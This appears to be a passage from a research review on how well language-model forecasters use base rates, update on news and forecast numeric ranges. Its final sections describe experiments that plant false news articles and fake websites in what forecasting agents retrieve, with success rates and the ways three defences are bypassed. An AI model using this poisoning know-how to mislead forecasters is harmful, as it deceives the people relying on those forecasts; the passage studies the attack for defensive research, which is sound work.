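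The study's Brier scores have a more basic problem. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its reported Brier score is 0.40. If a model answers Yes whenever its probability is above 50% and No whenever it is below, the squared error on a correct answer can't exceed 0.25. On a wrong answer it can't exceed 1. The worst possible score is therefore

$$0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$$

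With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy in the same category was 76% and its Brier score was 0.46, also above the maximum of 0.43.

The likely cause is a confusion between confidence in the answer and the probability of Yes. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, but didn't specify which of the two it meant. If a model answers No with 90% confidence, its probability of Yes is 10%. When the correct answer is No, entering 0.9 in the Brier formula as the probability of Yes raises the error from 0.01 to 0.81. The published examples also mix up the two numbers. For the question about MATS applications, the reported confidence of 0.35 in No was the model's probability of Yes, and its confidence in No was 0.65. The accuracy figures don't depend on these numbers, but the Brier scores and calibration errors do and can't be trusted.

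In one transcript, a model forecast on 11 June 2025 whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, it didn't know the index's current level and gave a probability of 34%. News snippets put the index near 6,000 and mentioned an analyst's target of 6,050, and the model raised its forecast to 54%. The question resolved No. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, meaning that the model gave too much weight to the latest headlines.

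The transcript suggests a simpler mistake about the base rate. The model reasoned that the index had to rise about 0.8% in two trading days and put the chance of that at 45% to 55%. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1% and no trend, the chance is about 28%. The news gave the model the fact it had been missing, but the model then overestimated how often such a rise happens.

The other example asked on 11 April 2025 whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. According to the main text, headlines about a possible increase made the model change its answer from No to Yes. The transcript in the appendix shows that it answered No both times, while its probability of Yes rose from 12% to 42%. This raised the odds of Yes about fivefold, which means the model treated the snippets as about five times as likely to appear if tariffs were going to exceed 150% as if they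 were not. The snippets reported rates as high as 145%, so it was reasonable to raise the probability somewhat. The question resolved No, but one outcome can't show whether 42% was too high.

### Laboratory problems with a known answer

For a real event, nobody knows what the right probability was, so psychologists set problems in which the base rate and the strength of the evidence are both given. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) uses one such problem to compare people with ChatGPT. Urn A contains two light balls and one dark ball, while urn B contains one light ball and two dark ones. Someone rolls a die to select the urn, using A for 1 to 3 and B for 4 to 6, and then draws a dark ball from it.

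The two urns start at even odds, and a dark ball is half as likely to come from A as from B, so the probability of A is 1/3. If A were used only on a throw of 1, the starting odds would be 1 to 5 and the answer would be 1/11. Someone who neglects the base rate answers 1/3 in both cases, while someone who ignores the ball answers 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. Changing which throws lead to A can therefore reveal either error.

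Earlier studies have found base-rate neglect in language models. *CogBias* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and earlier work in which models did better when the problem used counts of cases (such as "12 of the 29 questions with the report") instead of percentages.

Some tests described as measuring base-rate neglect measure something else. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) classifies the Linda puzzle as a test of base-rate neglect. The model is told that a woman called Linda was a student activist, and must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This is true however common bank tellers are, so the puzzle tests logic rather than the use of a base rate. It is also so famous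 that a model may remember the answer.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Each also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, which let the researchers calculate what its second answer should have been. Over 420 sessions per model, the second answers were close to the calculated ones.

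This version of the problem could hardly have detected base-rate neglect. In at least 99% of trials, the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that is so, the person who performed surgery must be the doctor, and a model that completely ignored the base rate of male and female doctors would still have given the right answer.

The order of the questions also affected the result. Claude gave 100% in all 210 sessions when Vitali and Banaji asked about surgery rates first, but its median answer was 95% when they asked about them last. Like people in an earlier experiment, both models harshly judged a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way. A model might therefore use a base rate about men and women in its own forecast but object to it in someone else's.

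Outside the laboratory, a forecaster has to find the base rate itself. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested whether models remembered 100 events from before their training data ended, such as the highest temperature in Miami on a particular day in 2023. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognize events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. GPT-5 was correct on every economics and politics event that it claimed to remember. These results are a reason to have a model look up past cases, since a base rate counted from false memories would be wrong, and applying Bayes' rule perfectly would not correct it.

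### Forecasts that move too little

Models can also fail to update their forecasts on news that should change them. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 test cases. Six open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each gave one forecast as of the question's opening date and another after seeing a headline or short snippet from a later date. The researchers compared each model's shift with the shift in the human crowd's forecast over the same period.

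The best model moved in the same direction as the crowd (up, down or no change) in only 35% of cases. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' changes were far too small, but the comparison is unfair to the models. The crowd had followed all the news since the question opened, while the models saw one news item. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't match a crowd that moved from 30% to 34%.

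The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare because the researchers converted the crowd's probabilities to a different scale, on which 100% becomes 0.73. Their measure of error squares the difference between the two changes, so it can't show whether a model changed its forecast too little or too much.

A simpler version of the test gives better evidence that models are cautious about changing forecasts. Yuan and colleagues asked the models only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter model now agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. Both it and the 7-billion-parameter model chose "not at all" too often.

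Giving these models every news item since the question opened, rather than just the latest, made them less accurate. Agreement for the 8-billion-parameter model fell to 44%. When the crowd's forecast had not moved, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" 278 times instead of 221. So the same model was too cautious with one item and too ready to raise its forecast with several, roughly as we would expect if it was counting items instead of judging how much each one added.

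Larger models show a different form of caution when an outcome is almost certain. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the models usually gave a lower probability than the market price on markets that resolved Yes, even though their prompts included that price. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the price more closely. Because the comparison covers only markets that resolved Yes, it can't distinguish caution from a general lean towards No. Staying below the price was also not always a mistake. Over 1,367 events, mostly in sports, GPT-5's probabilities were better calibrated than the market's, with an average calibration error of 4.2 percentage points against 6.9.

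Several models beat the market when they forecast far ahead, but in the last hours before an event, market prices reflected breaking news faster and were more accurate. The models may have lagged as much because they retrieved news slowly as because they updated too little on it.

Pulling probabilities towards 50% can make a forecaster both too cautious about near-certain events and too credulous about rare ones. If a forecaster moves every probability halfway towards 50%, an event with a true chance of 95% gets 72.5%, which looks too cautious, and an event with a true chance of 5% gets 27.5%, which looks too credulous. On a set where 85% of questions resolve No, overestimates are much more common than underestimates, so the average forecast is far too high. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts averaged 33% even before it was given any news. Platt scaling can correct this pull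 towards 50%.

Another fault is favoring the status quo. Most questions ask whether something will change, so a model that expects no change answers No. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested for this bias with questions about research, some with the answer Yes and others altered so that the answer was No. GPT-4o got 19% of the Yes versions and 77% of the No versions right. GPT-5.4 instead favored Yes, getting 64% and 40% right. After a correction for bias, both models were close to chance.

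This tendency to favor one answer can look like skill. On a test where 15% of questions resolve Yes, those rates would give GPT-4o 68% accuracy and GPT-5.4 only 43%, although neither model could predict which scientific results would occur. GPT-4o would appear to account for base rates only because it often answers No.

Models' forecasts may also depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on paired scenarios with opposite outcomes. Fourteen overestimated the chance of good outcomes, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models were pessimistic. Lu and Zhang call their models' high forecasts "optimism bias", but they mean a lean towards Yes, whether or not Yes is good news. A model that overestimates the chance of good outcomes would underestimate the chance that Tether becomes insolvent, while one that leans towards Yes would overestimate it.

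The most recent direct evidence on updating is more encouraging. In the Forecast-Dojo test, agents forecast the same events repeatedly as news arrived. Averaged over the 12 models, the Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. (Questions with many options produce higher scores, so these figures aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.) Forecasts made without access to news didn't improve. The largest gains came at the dates when agents recorded the most new evidence, so the agents were learning from the news and not just gaining confidence as time passed.

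The agents still learned less than traders did. The best model scored 0.546, while market prices scored 0.498. Ye and colleagues also let the agents keep a notebook of their earlier forecast and reasons from one date to the next. This could have helped them notice which reports were new, or made them stick to an outdated opinion. The notebook cut the cost of research by a median of 24%, but only six of the 12 models forecast better with it.

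## Forecasts of ranges in simulated and real growth data

Many useful forecasts are of amounts, such as how many people will be in hospital in March. If the amount has been growing fast, the forecaster has to judge how often such growth continues and how far it goes before it stops. In experiments from May 2026, more capable language models gave worse ranges for growing amounts than weaker models did, but did better on yes-or-no questions about the same data.

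### How to score a range

A forecaster can give a range as a set of quantiles. The 90th percentile, or p90, is the number that the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten, and p50 is the median. For a stated value q at level τ (0.9 for p90) and an outcome y, the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, is

$$\tau\,(y - q) \ \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(q - y) \ \text{ if } y < q$$

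A lower loss is better. Suppose the p90 is 150. If the outcome is 110, the loss is 0.1 × 40 = 4. If the outcome is 190, the loss is 0.9 × 40 = 36. Raising the p90 by one unit adds 0.1 to the loss when the outcome is below it and reduces the loss by 0.9 when the outcome is above it. These effects balance on average when the outcome falls below the p90 90% of the time, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the p90 they actually believe.

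Doubling the average loss over many evenly spaced quantiles gives a close approximation to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The exact formula is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - o_x\right)^2 dx$$

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and o_x is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question with x as its threshold, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

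### Forecasting a computer game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, collect gold and fight. A model receives a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. For each of 2,310 numeric questions from 11 games, it gives five quantiles from p10 to p90. Poor retrieval or reading does not explain bad forecasts, because there is no news to search for and the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely could read current values from the report almost perfectly.

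In one game, the treasury of a civilization called Komi grew from 50 to 261 gold in 60 turns and never fell in the reported figures. At the same percentage growth rate, it would pass 80,000 by turn 270. But a companion study, which Lee and colleagues cite as an anonymous submission, found that treasuries in these games ended more than 40% below their peak in 91% of cases.

The nine models' average CRPS rose from 0.134 of the scoring range at turn 90 to 0.639 at turn 270. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range scores at most 0.333 if the outcome falls inside it, so the late forecasts were probably worse than an even spread. The task may be no easier for people. Ten volunteers answered 24 of the questions, and their average forecast scored 0.154, while an even spread scored 0.152.

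The companion study compared 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At turn 270, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.42, so stronger models tended to give worse ranges. The correlation was −0.50 for the four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall.

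Near-duplicate models don't explain the result. When the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the correlation for all quantities strengthened to −0.68. But they computed their confidence intervals by resampling the models and not the questions, so the intervals don't account for luck in which 11 games the test included.

### Epidemics that always slow down

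To isolate the effect of growth, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics. On each day,

$$\text{new infections} = \beta \times \frac{S \times I}{N}$$

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number infected, N is the population and β is the rate of transmission. At first S is almost equal to N, and infections grow exponentially. As S shrinks, growth slows and then reverses. Each epidemic also had an intervention that cut β by 30% to 70% at some point between days 70 and 149. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers, without a label, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

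The matched control series grew by a steady amount and then dropped, temporarily in one version and permanently in another. Stronger models did better on the permanent version. The study reports inconsistent results for the temporary version, with a correlation of +0.59 in one place, +0.52 in another and no relationship in a third, but stronger models did not do worse in any of them.

| Series | Number of series or questions | Models | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
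|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, turn 270 | about 330 | 28 | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | 50 | 26 | −0.57 |
| Linear growth, permanent drop | 50 | 27 | +0.70 |
| COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | 28 | −0.49 |
| US measles, 16 weeks ahead | 1,339 | 28 | −0.40 |

A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't put stronger models at a disadvantage. The researchers conclude that accelerating growth is the cause, but they did not test cases where accelerating growth continued. All 50 epidemics slowed down, which gave an advantage to any forecaster who always expects growth to stop.

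The same objection applies to three of the four sets of real data. The researchers chose the COVID-19 series, 19 metropolitan housing markets and 12 episodes of hyperinflation because the growth had stopped. They treat the housing and hyperinflation results as indicating only direction, because the samples are small.

The measles data are a fairer test because they cover every state and season with enough usable records, whether or not the outbreak was severe. They run from 1928 to 1962, before the United States had a vaccine. But the result depends heavily on the three Mistral models. Without them, the correlation weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant.

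### Which part of the range goes wrong

The stronger models lose most at the p90 when the score is split by quantile. They extrapolate growth more aggressively, which raises the upper quantiles but leaves the p10 roughly unchanged. In the game questions, the distance from the median to the p90 increased with capability (correlation 0.75). The distance from the p10 to the median also increased (0.70), so the median must have risen too.

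On average, the models' p90s were too low, despite these high ones. At turn 270, only 61% of outcomes for the four quantities that often fall were below the p90, when 90% should have been. For measles 16 weeks ahead, the figure was 21%. Stronger models came closer to 90% in both cases but still scored worse, because when they overshot, they overshot by enormous amounts. Calibration depends only on how often the outcome is below the p90, while the pinball loss also depends on how far below it is.

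The choice of scale may explain part of the stronger models' deficit. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, note that the CRPS penalizes overestimating a growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. With 1,000 cases, a forecast four times too low misses by 750, while one four times too high misses by 3,000. Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring makes the two errors equal. When Bosse and colleagues did this with European COVID-19 forecasts, the ranking of the forecasting models changed. The absolute scale still makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

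### Model size and later training in Llama-3.1

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama-3.1, released in 2024, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They tested each size as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an "instruct" model, trained further to follow instructions and behave well. Each model continued 100 artificial epidemics and 100 linear series ten times. The table shows the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean excludes the highest and lowest scores.

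| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear series, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Greater size and later training each increased the error on the epidemics, and together they increased it far more. The later training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Neither change had much effect on the linear series.

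No epidemic had more than a million people, so an error of 10¹⁶ means that the forecasts grew far beyond the whole population. The models were given only a list of numbers to continue, with no instructions and no sign that the numbers represented people. That is quite different from answering a question about an epidemic. The experiment also can't identify which part of the later training made the forecasts worse, because Meta doesn't release the intermediate versions.

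### How a single threshold hides the error

Suppose weekly cases of a disease are 100, 200, 400 and 800. If they kept doubling, they would reach 12,800 four weeks later, but instead they level off at 1,200. The table compares a cautious forecaster with one who extrapolates.

| Quantile | Cautious forecast | Extrapolating forecast | Cautious loss | Extrapolating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p10 | 400 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
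| p25 | 600 | 800 | 150 | 100 |
| p50 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 400 |
| p75 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| p90 | 2,500 | 12,800 | 130 | 1,160 |
| Average | | | 112 | 588 |

The extrapolating forecaster's loss is about five times as high. If the question is only whether cases will exceed 800, drawing straight lines between the quantiles gives a probability of 62.5% for the cautious forecaster and 75% for the extrapolating one. Cases did exceed 800, so the Brier scores are 0.14 and 0.06, and the extrapolating forecaster scores better. A threshold of 5,000 would reverse the result, because the extrapolating forecaster gives cases a 31% chance of exceeding it and the cautious one gives them less than 10%.

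The companion study found the same reversal in real forecasts. For the game quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy, as measured by CRPS, was −0.51. When the researchers turned the same quantiles into answers to yes-or-no questions, with the median outcome as the threshold, the correlation was +0.50. For measles, stronger models did better at all nine thresholds tested, up to the 90th percentile of outcomes. The worst overshoots must therefore be at values that real outbreaks rarely reach, where question writers have little reason to set a threshold.

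ForecastBench can't detect this error directly because all its questions are yes-or-no, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's explanation of the benchmark.

### Whether the missing fact is a base rate

The best range in the example depends on how often such growth continues. If cases had reached 12,800, the average loss would have been 5,572 for the cautious forecaster and 2,948 for the other, an advantage of 2,624 for extrapolating. When cases level off at 1,200, extrapolating costs an extra 476. If these are the only two possible outcomes, extrapolating is better whenever growth continues more than

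$$\frac{476}{476 + 2{,}624} \approx 15\%$$

of the time. Four weeks of case numbers can't tell a forecaster whether the true rate is 5% or 30%. That takes a count of similar outbreaks.

The treasury forecasts partly support this reading. Lee and colleagues report that by the last two forecast points, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the stated p10, when only a tenth should have. The forecasts therefore underestimated how often treasuries collapse. But stronger models were no worse than weaker ones at placing the p10 for quantities that often fall, so this error doesn't explain why the stronger models scored worse overall.

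The measles results fit this interpretation less well. On average, 79% of outcomes 16 weeks ahead were above the models' p90, so expecting growth to stop sooner would have made many of those forecasts worse. For measles, the models probably lacked knowledge of how large outbreaks get and when they peak, which a single frequency can't describe.

Some models also had relevant knowledge that they didn't use. When asked directly about the 12 hyperinflation episodes, four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. But stronger models still did worse than weaker ones when the forecasting prompt named the country and period, which resembles base-rate neglect. Naming COVID-19 did remove the stronger models' disadvantage, though the models may have memorized how the pandemic went.

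The base-rate explanation is therefore plausible but not established. To test it directly, researchers could use a set of series in which some growth continues and some stops, tell the models how often each happened in similar past cases, and measure whether this improves their upper quantiles.

### Why bots can still do well on numeric questions

The bot team slightly outscored the Pros on FutureEval's numeric questions in spring 2026, but the sample was small. Even if the lead held up on a larger sample, it would be compatible with the growth experiments. Tournament questions resolve within weeks or months, and many concern quantities, such as Tesla's deliveries, that rarely multiply in that time. The bots can also search for current figures and comparable cases, which the models in the growth experiments could not. FutureEval compares bots with people, while the companion study compares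 models with one another, so the strongest models could do worse than weaker ones and still beat the Pros.

Newer models seem to be improving on ordinary numeric questions. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the 2025 silver shortage would be. Intervals from newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models generally contained more of the outcomes than those from their predecessors. But even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained 79.1% of outcomes, so they were still too narrow.

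Most models' forecast ranges contained over 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Some of that decline may come from grouping questions by the size of their outcomes, which puts more of the unexpectedly high outcomes in the top group.

The scoring rule also matters. FutureEval's head-to-head score is logarithmic, and Bracher and colleagues point out that logarithmic scores ignore how far the rest of the predicted probability was from the outcome. In the example with 1,200 cases, if the extrapolating forecaster raised the p90 from 12,800 to 1.28 million, the probability near 1,200 and the logarithmic score would stay the same, but the average pinball loss would rise by about 25,000. A health service that bought supplies for the p90 would prepare for a hundred times as many cases.

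## Experiments and cases in which someone misleads the forecaster

Someone can mislead a forecaster in three main ways. They can plant false news among the documents that the system retrieves. A government or company can also hide or feign its intentions, so that even accurate reports mislead, as when newspapers truthfully describe peace talks while one side prepares to attack. Someone can also tamper with the source used to settle a question, which changes the recorded answer rather than the evidence. Planted news is the easiest to study, because researchers can add a false article to a question and change nothing else.

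### One to ten false articles

Lu and Zhang planted false articles for the same 500 questions on which their small models had done worse with genuine news than without it. They tested three forecasters: Qwen2.5-7B with its original prompt, the same model with the base-rate prompt and stricter filter, and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The forecasters searched 17.4 million English articles from about 10,600 publishers, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Lu and Zhang added the false articles only to their own copy of this collection.

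They counted how often the articles moved a forecast across 50%. A forecast was eligible if it started on the opposite side of 50% from the answer the articles supported, such as a forecast of 30% when the articles argued for Yes. A single article arguing for Yes moved 56% of the eligible forecasts from Qwen with the original prompt. Three articles moved 70%, five moved 74% and ten moved 89%.

The table gives the results for five articles. "Against the forecast" means that the articles opposed whatever the model had said without them.

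| Forecaster | Articles argue | Eligible forecasts moved across 50% | After subtracting the placebo | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original prompt | Yes | 74% | 44 points | 0.250, 0.451 |
| Qwen, original prompt | No | 62% | 45 points | 0.250, 0.217 |
| Qwen, original prompt | Against the forecast | 69% | 46 points | 0.250, 0.346 |
| Qwen, stricter version | Yes | 77% | 54 points | 0.184, 0.432 |
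| Qwen, stricter version | No | 65% | 41 points | 0.184, 0.177 |
| Qwen, stricter version | Against the forecast | 73% | 50 points | 0.184, 0.372 |
| Hermes | Yes | 76% | 45 points | 0.226, 0.367 |

Lu and Zhang summarize these results as 69% to 73% across three forecasters, but that range covers only the two versions of Qwen. They tested Hermes only with articles arguing for Yes. Qwen had written those articles, so the Hermes result shows that they can work on a model that didn't write them.

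The stricter version's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37 when the articles opposed its forecasts. Both versions of Qwen scored slightly better than before when the articles argued for No, so a good score doesn't rule out planted news. Both versions' forecasts had been far too high, and the false articles brought the average closer to the truth by lowering them.

### Flips from chance and from neutral articles

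Some of these forecasts would have crossed 50% even without the false articles. Lu and Zhang ran Qwen twice without them, changing only the random numbers that vary its wording, and 12% of forecasts crossed 50% between runs. A small random change can move a forecast of 48% past 50%, so anyone who ignored chance would wrongly attribute that change to the false articles.

These models also tend to raise their forecasts as they read more about a topic, whatever the text argues. As a placebo, Lu and Zhang added five articles per question that were meant to be balanced. These moved 30% of Qwen's eligible forecasts up across 50% and 17% down across it. Five articles arguing for Yes moved 74% up across 50%, so only 44 percentage points of that can be attributed to the false claims.

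There was no single-article placebo, so the 56% can't be corrected exactly. If one neutral article would move between 12% and 30% of forecasts, the false claim accounts for roughly 26 to 44 of the 56 percentage points.

Subtracting the effect of the neutral placebo articles may also overcorrect. The published example of a neutral article, on whether Tether would become insolvent, reports subpoenas from two US regulators and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. A reader who believed it would reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of insolvency. If many of the neutral articles contained evidence like this, the corrected figures understate the effect of planted news.

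Five false articles raised Qwen's forecast on the Tether question itself from 15% to 95%, multiplying the odds by more than 100. The market price was 9%, and the question resolved No. One article announced that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, so 95% was a sensible forecast for anyone who believed it. Qwen's error was treating the reports as true, and better arithmetic with base rates would not have helped much.

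### Publisher names and stricter filters

The publisher's name made almost no difference. The same false articles raised the average forecast by 21.5 percentage points when they carried the names of major news agencies, 21.2 with obscure names and 21.4 with names common in the archive. A careful human reader would probably trust an unknown website less.

The relevance filter didn't help either. On its scale from 1 to 6, the planted false articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4, because the false ones were written for the question. A stricter filter therefore discards mostly genuine news. With the original filter, Qwen kept at most ten articles, of which 4.1 on average were false. With the stricter one, it kept at most five, of which 3.7 were false.

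Lu and Zhang conclude that the stricter version, though more accurate on ordinary news, was more vulnerable. Articles arguing for Yes raised its average forecast by 22 points after subtracting the placebo, compared with 18 for the original version. The smaller share of genuine news is a plausible cause, but Lu and Zhang also changed the prompt. The stricter version's forecasts also started lower, which left more room to rise. Articles arguing for No moved slightly fewer of its forecasts across 50% than of the original version's (41 points compared with 45, after subtracting the placebo).

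The base-rate prompt may have contributed, because it told Qwen to stay near the base rate unless reports described concrete, confirmed developments. That is good advice for speculative news, but a planted article can claim that a development is confirmed.

### Where three defences stopped working

Lu and Zhang then tried three defences on Qwen with the original prompt.

| Defence | Where it worked | Where protection ended |
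|---|---|---|
| Accept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers | Articles from unknown publishers moved 14% of forecasts, about as many as chance | When the publisher's name was itself false, they moved 77% |
| Forecast from each article separately and take the median | One false article moved 18% | Five false articles often outnumbered the genuine ones and moved 52% |
| Remove text that a language model finds unusually predictable | It removed all the original false articles and 5% of genuine ones | Less predictable false articles mostly passed, and moved 67% |

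Limiting the publishers did not reduce accuracy on these questions, which came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It could reduce accuracy on an obscure subject, where the only good report may come from a local paper outside the 2,000. Forecasting from each article separately is the most attractive of the three for ordinary use, since it also improved Qwen's score when nobody was attacking.

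The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and follow fixed steps. They can't open an original document, look for a denial or check why no other outlet has the story. Each false article was also certain to enter the archive, while a false article outside the experiment might not enter it in time. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be harder to mislead.

### Fake websites and deep-research agents

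An earlier experiment tested commercial agents that search widely before they answer. It was a side experiment in *FutureX*, a live test of forecasting agents that began in 2025, and it used five fake websites. In July 2025 the researchers asked the agents questions such as which team would win the 2026 NBA championship, and tried to get them to give an unlikely answer. One such answer was the Shanghai Sharks, a Chinese basketball team that doesn't play in the NBA.

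The fake websites misled OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen on all five questions, even though these agents also read other sources. They did not mislead Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research on any question, and it did not cite the fake site even when prompted to visit it.

The test was harsher than Lu and Zhang's in one respect, because the user's question linked to the fake site and described it as breaking news. The researchers also revised a site if it failed to mislead an agent. The test therefore shows that these agents could be misled, but not how often they would find and believe an ordinary false page. It covered four agents and five questions, so it is closer to a set of case studies than a measurement.

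*FutureX* suggests that Gemini may have benefited from Google's information on the reliability of websites. If so, the protection came from the search service rather than the language model, and the same model would lose it with a different search tool.

### Tests on models from 2026

Larger models were not more sceptical. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Grok 4.20 on 183 questions about share prices and 308 questions from prediction markets and ForecastBench about sports, politics and the economy. In the simplest test, a model read passages from five news articles, the first of which was false.

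On the share-price questions, the false article reversed 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it, averaged over three of the models. On the other questions it reversed 74%, averaged over four. Politics had the highest rate, at 88%, and sports the lowest, at 51%. Chance accounts for little of this, since 17% of the opposing share-price forecasts reversed in a second run without the article, as did 5% of those on the other questions when the system had not retrieved it.

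The false article also reversed 76% of forecasts of price changes large enough to act on. These are harder to reverse than forecasts of small changes, where a shift from +0.2% to −0.2% is enough. In one example, a system predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After it retrieved a false report that a regulator had fined the company $2.5 billion, it predicted a 2.4% fall.

As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article from the same period in first place. It changed 22% of decisions on share prices, while the false one changed 64%. They take this as evidence that the false claim, rather than the presence of a new document, caused most of the effect. That seems right, but it doesn't show that models believe false news more readily than true news, because the false article addressed the question directly, while the genuine one was an article the system had not chosen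 to retrieve. A true report of a $2.5 billion fine would presumably have changed far more than 22% of decisions.

The models could not reliably recognize the false articles on their own. When Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, they answered yes for 98% of the false passages but also for 46% of the genuine ones. One passage in five was false, so the share of flagged passages that really were false was

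$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.979}{0.2 \times 0.979 + 0.8 \times 0.457} \approx 35\%$$

If only one news article in a thousand were false, the figure would be about 0.2%. The models do have some useful information about which passages are false, though. When told that exactly one of the five was false, a hint that a live forecaster never gets, they identified it 94% of the time.

The models seldom questioned the false event. When they forecast from a single search, they relied on it in their written reasons in 95% of forecasts and questioned it in 6%.

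### Why wide searches find more planted news

A false article can mislead a system only if the system finds it. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions. One was the AIA Forecaster, which Stadie helped develop with Alur and colleagues. In the rebuilt version, ten agents each run up to six searches, and a supervising model reviews their forecasts. The other was xAI's ForecastBench entry, which averages eight separate runs of Grok 4.20. The table shows how often each system found the false article through its own searches, and the share of opposed forecasts that reversed, whether or not the system had found the article.

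| Subject | Single search: found, reversed | AIA Forecaster: found, reversed | Grok system: found, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

The systems that searched more widely found the article far more often. If one search has a 17% chance of finding it, ten independent searches have a chance of 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%, which is close to the AIA Forecaster's 88%. So the wide searching that helps on obscure subjects also makes a system more likely to find a false page.

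Using many agents didn't reliably correct the mistake. The researchers forced a false article into the first search of each agent in the AIA Forecaster. When the system ran on the three models other than Grok 4.20, the article reversed 54% of opposed forecasts, compared with 80% for a forecaster that searched once. Each agent read about 22 passages instead of five, so the false one had less influence. But when the system ran on Grok 4.20, the article reversed 96% of opposed forecasts.

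The AIA Forecaster's supervising model flagged in 29% of attacked runs that the event came from a single report or that no other coverage mentioned it, but this rarely led to a better forecast. The supervisor could replace the agents' average only if it had high confidence in its own forecast. It replaced the average in 15 of the 180 runs where the system did its own searching, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article.

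The main reason for caution about these rates is that the archive held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages for each period. The systems had no access to the live web, the companies' own search rankings or, in Grok's case, posts on X. A false article might be much harder to find among everything online. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the planted articles from an archive of 17.4 million, so a larger archive doesn't necessarily keep forecasters from finding an article written for the question.

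The test also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out after it, and the results don't show how they would respond. The more recent and larger models in the test were at least as easy to mislead as Lu and Zhang's small ones, though the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

Neither experiment gave the false articles to human forecasters, so it is still unknown how much more easily AI forecasters are misled than skilled people. People can also fall for planted news. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake 2021 press release about Walmart and the digital currency Litecoin, whose price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

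### Two false articles that contradict each other

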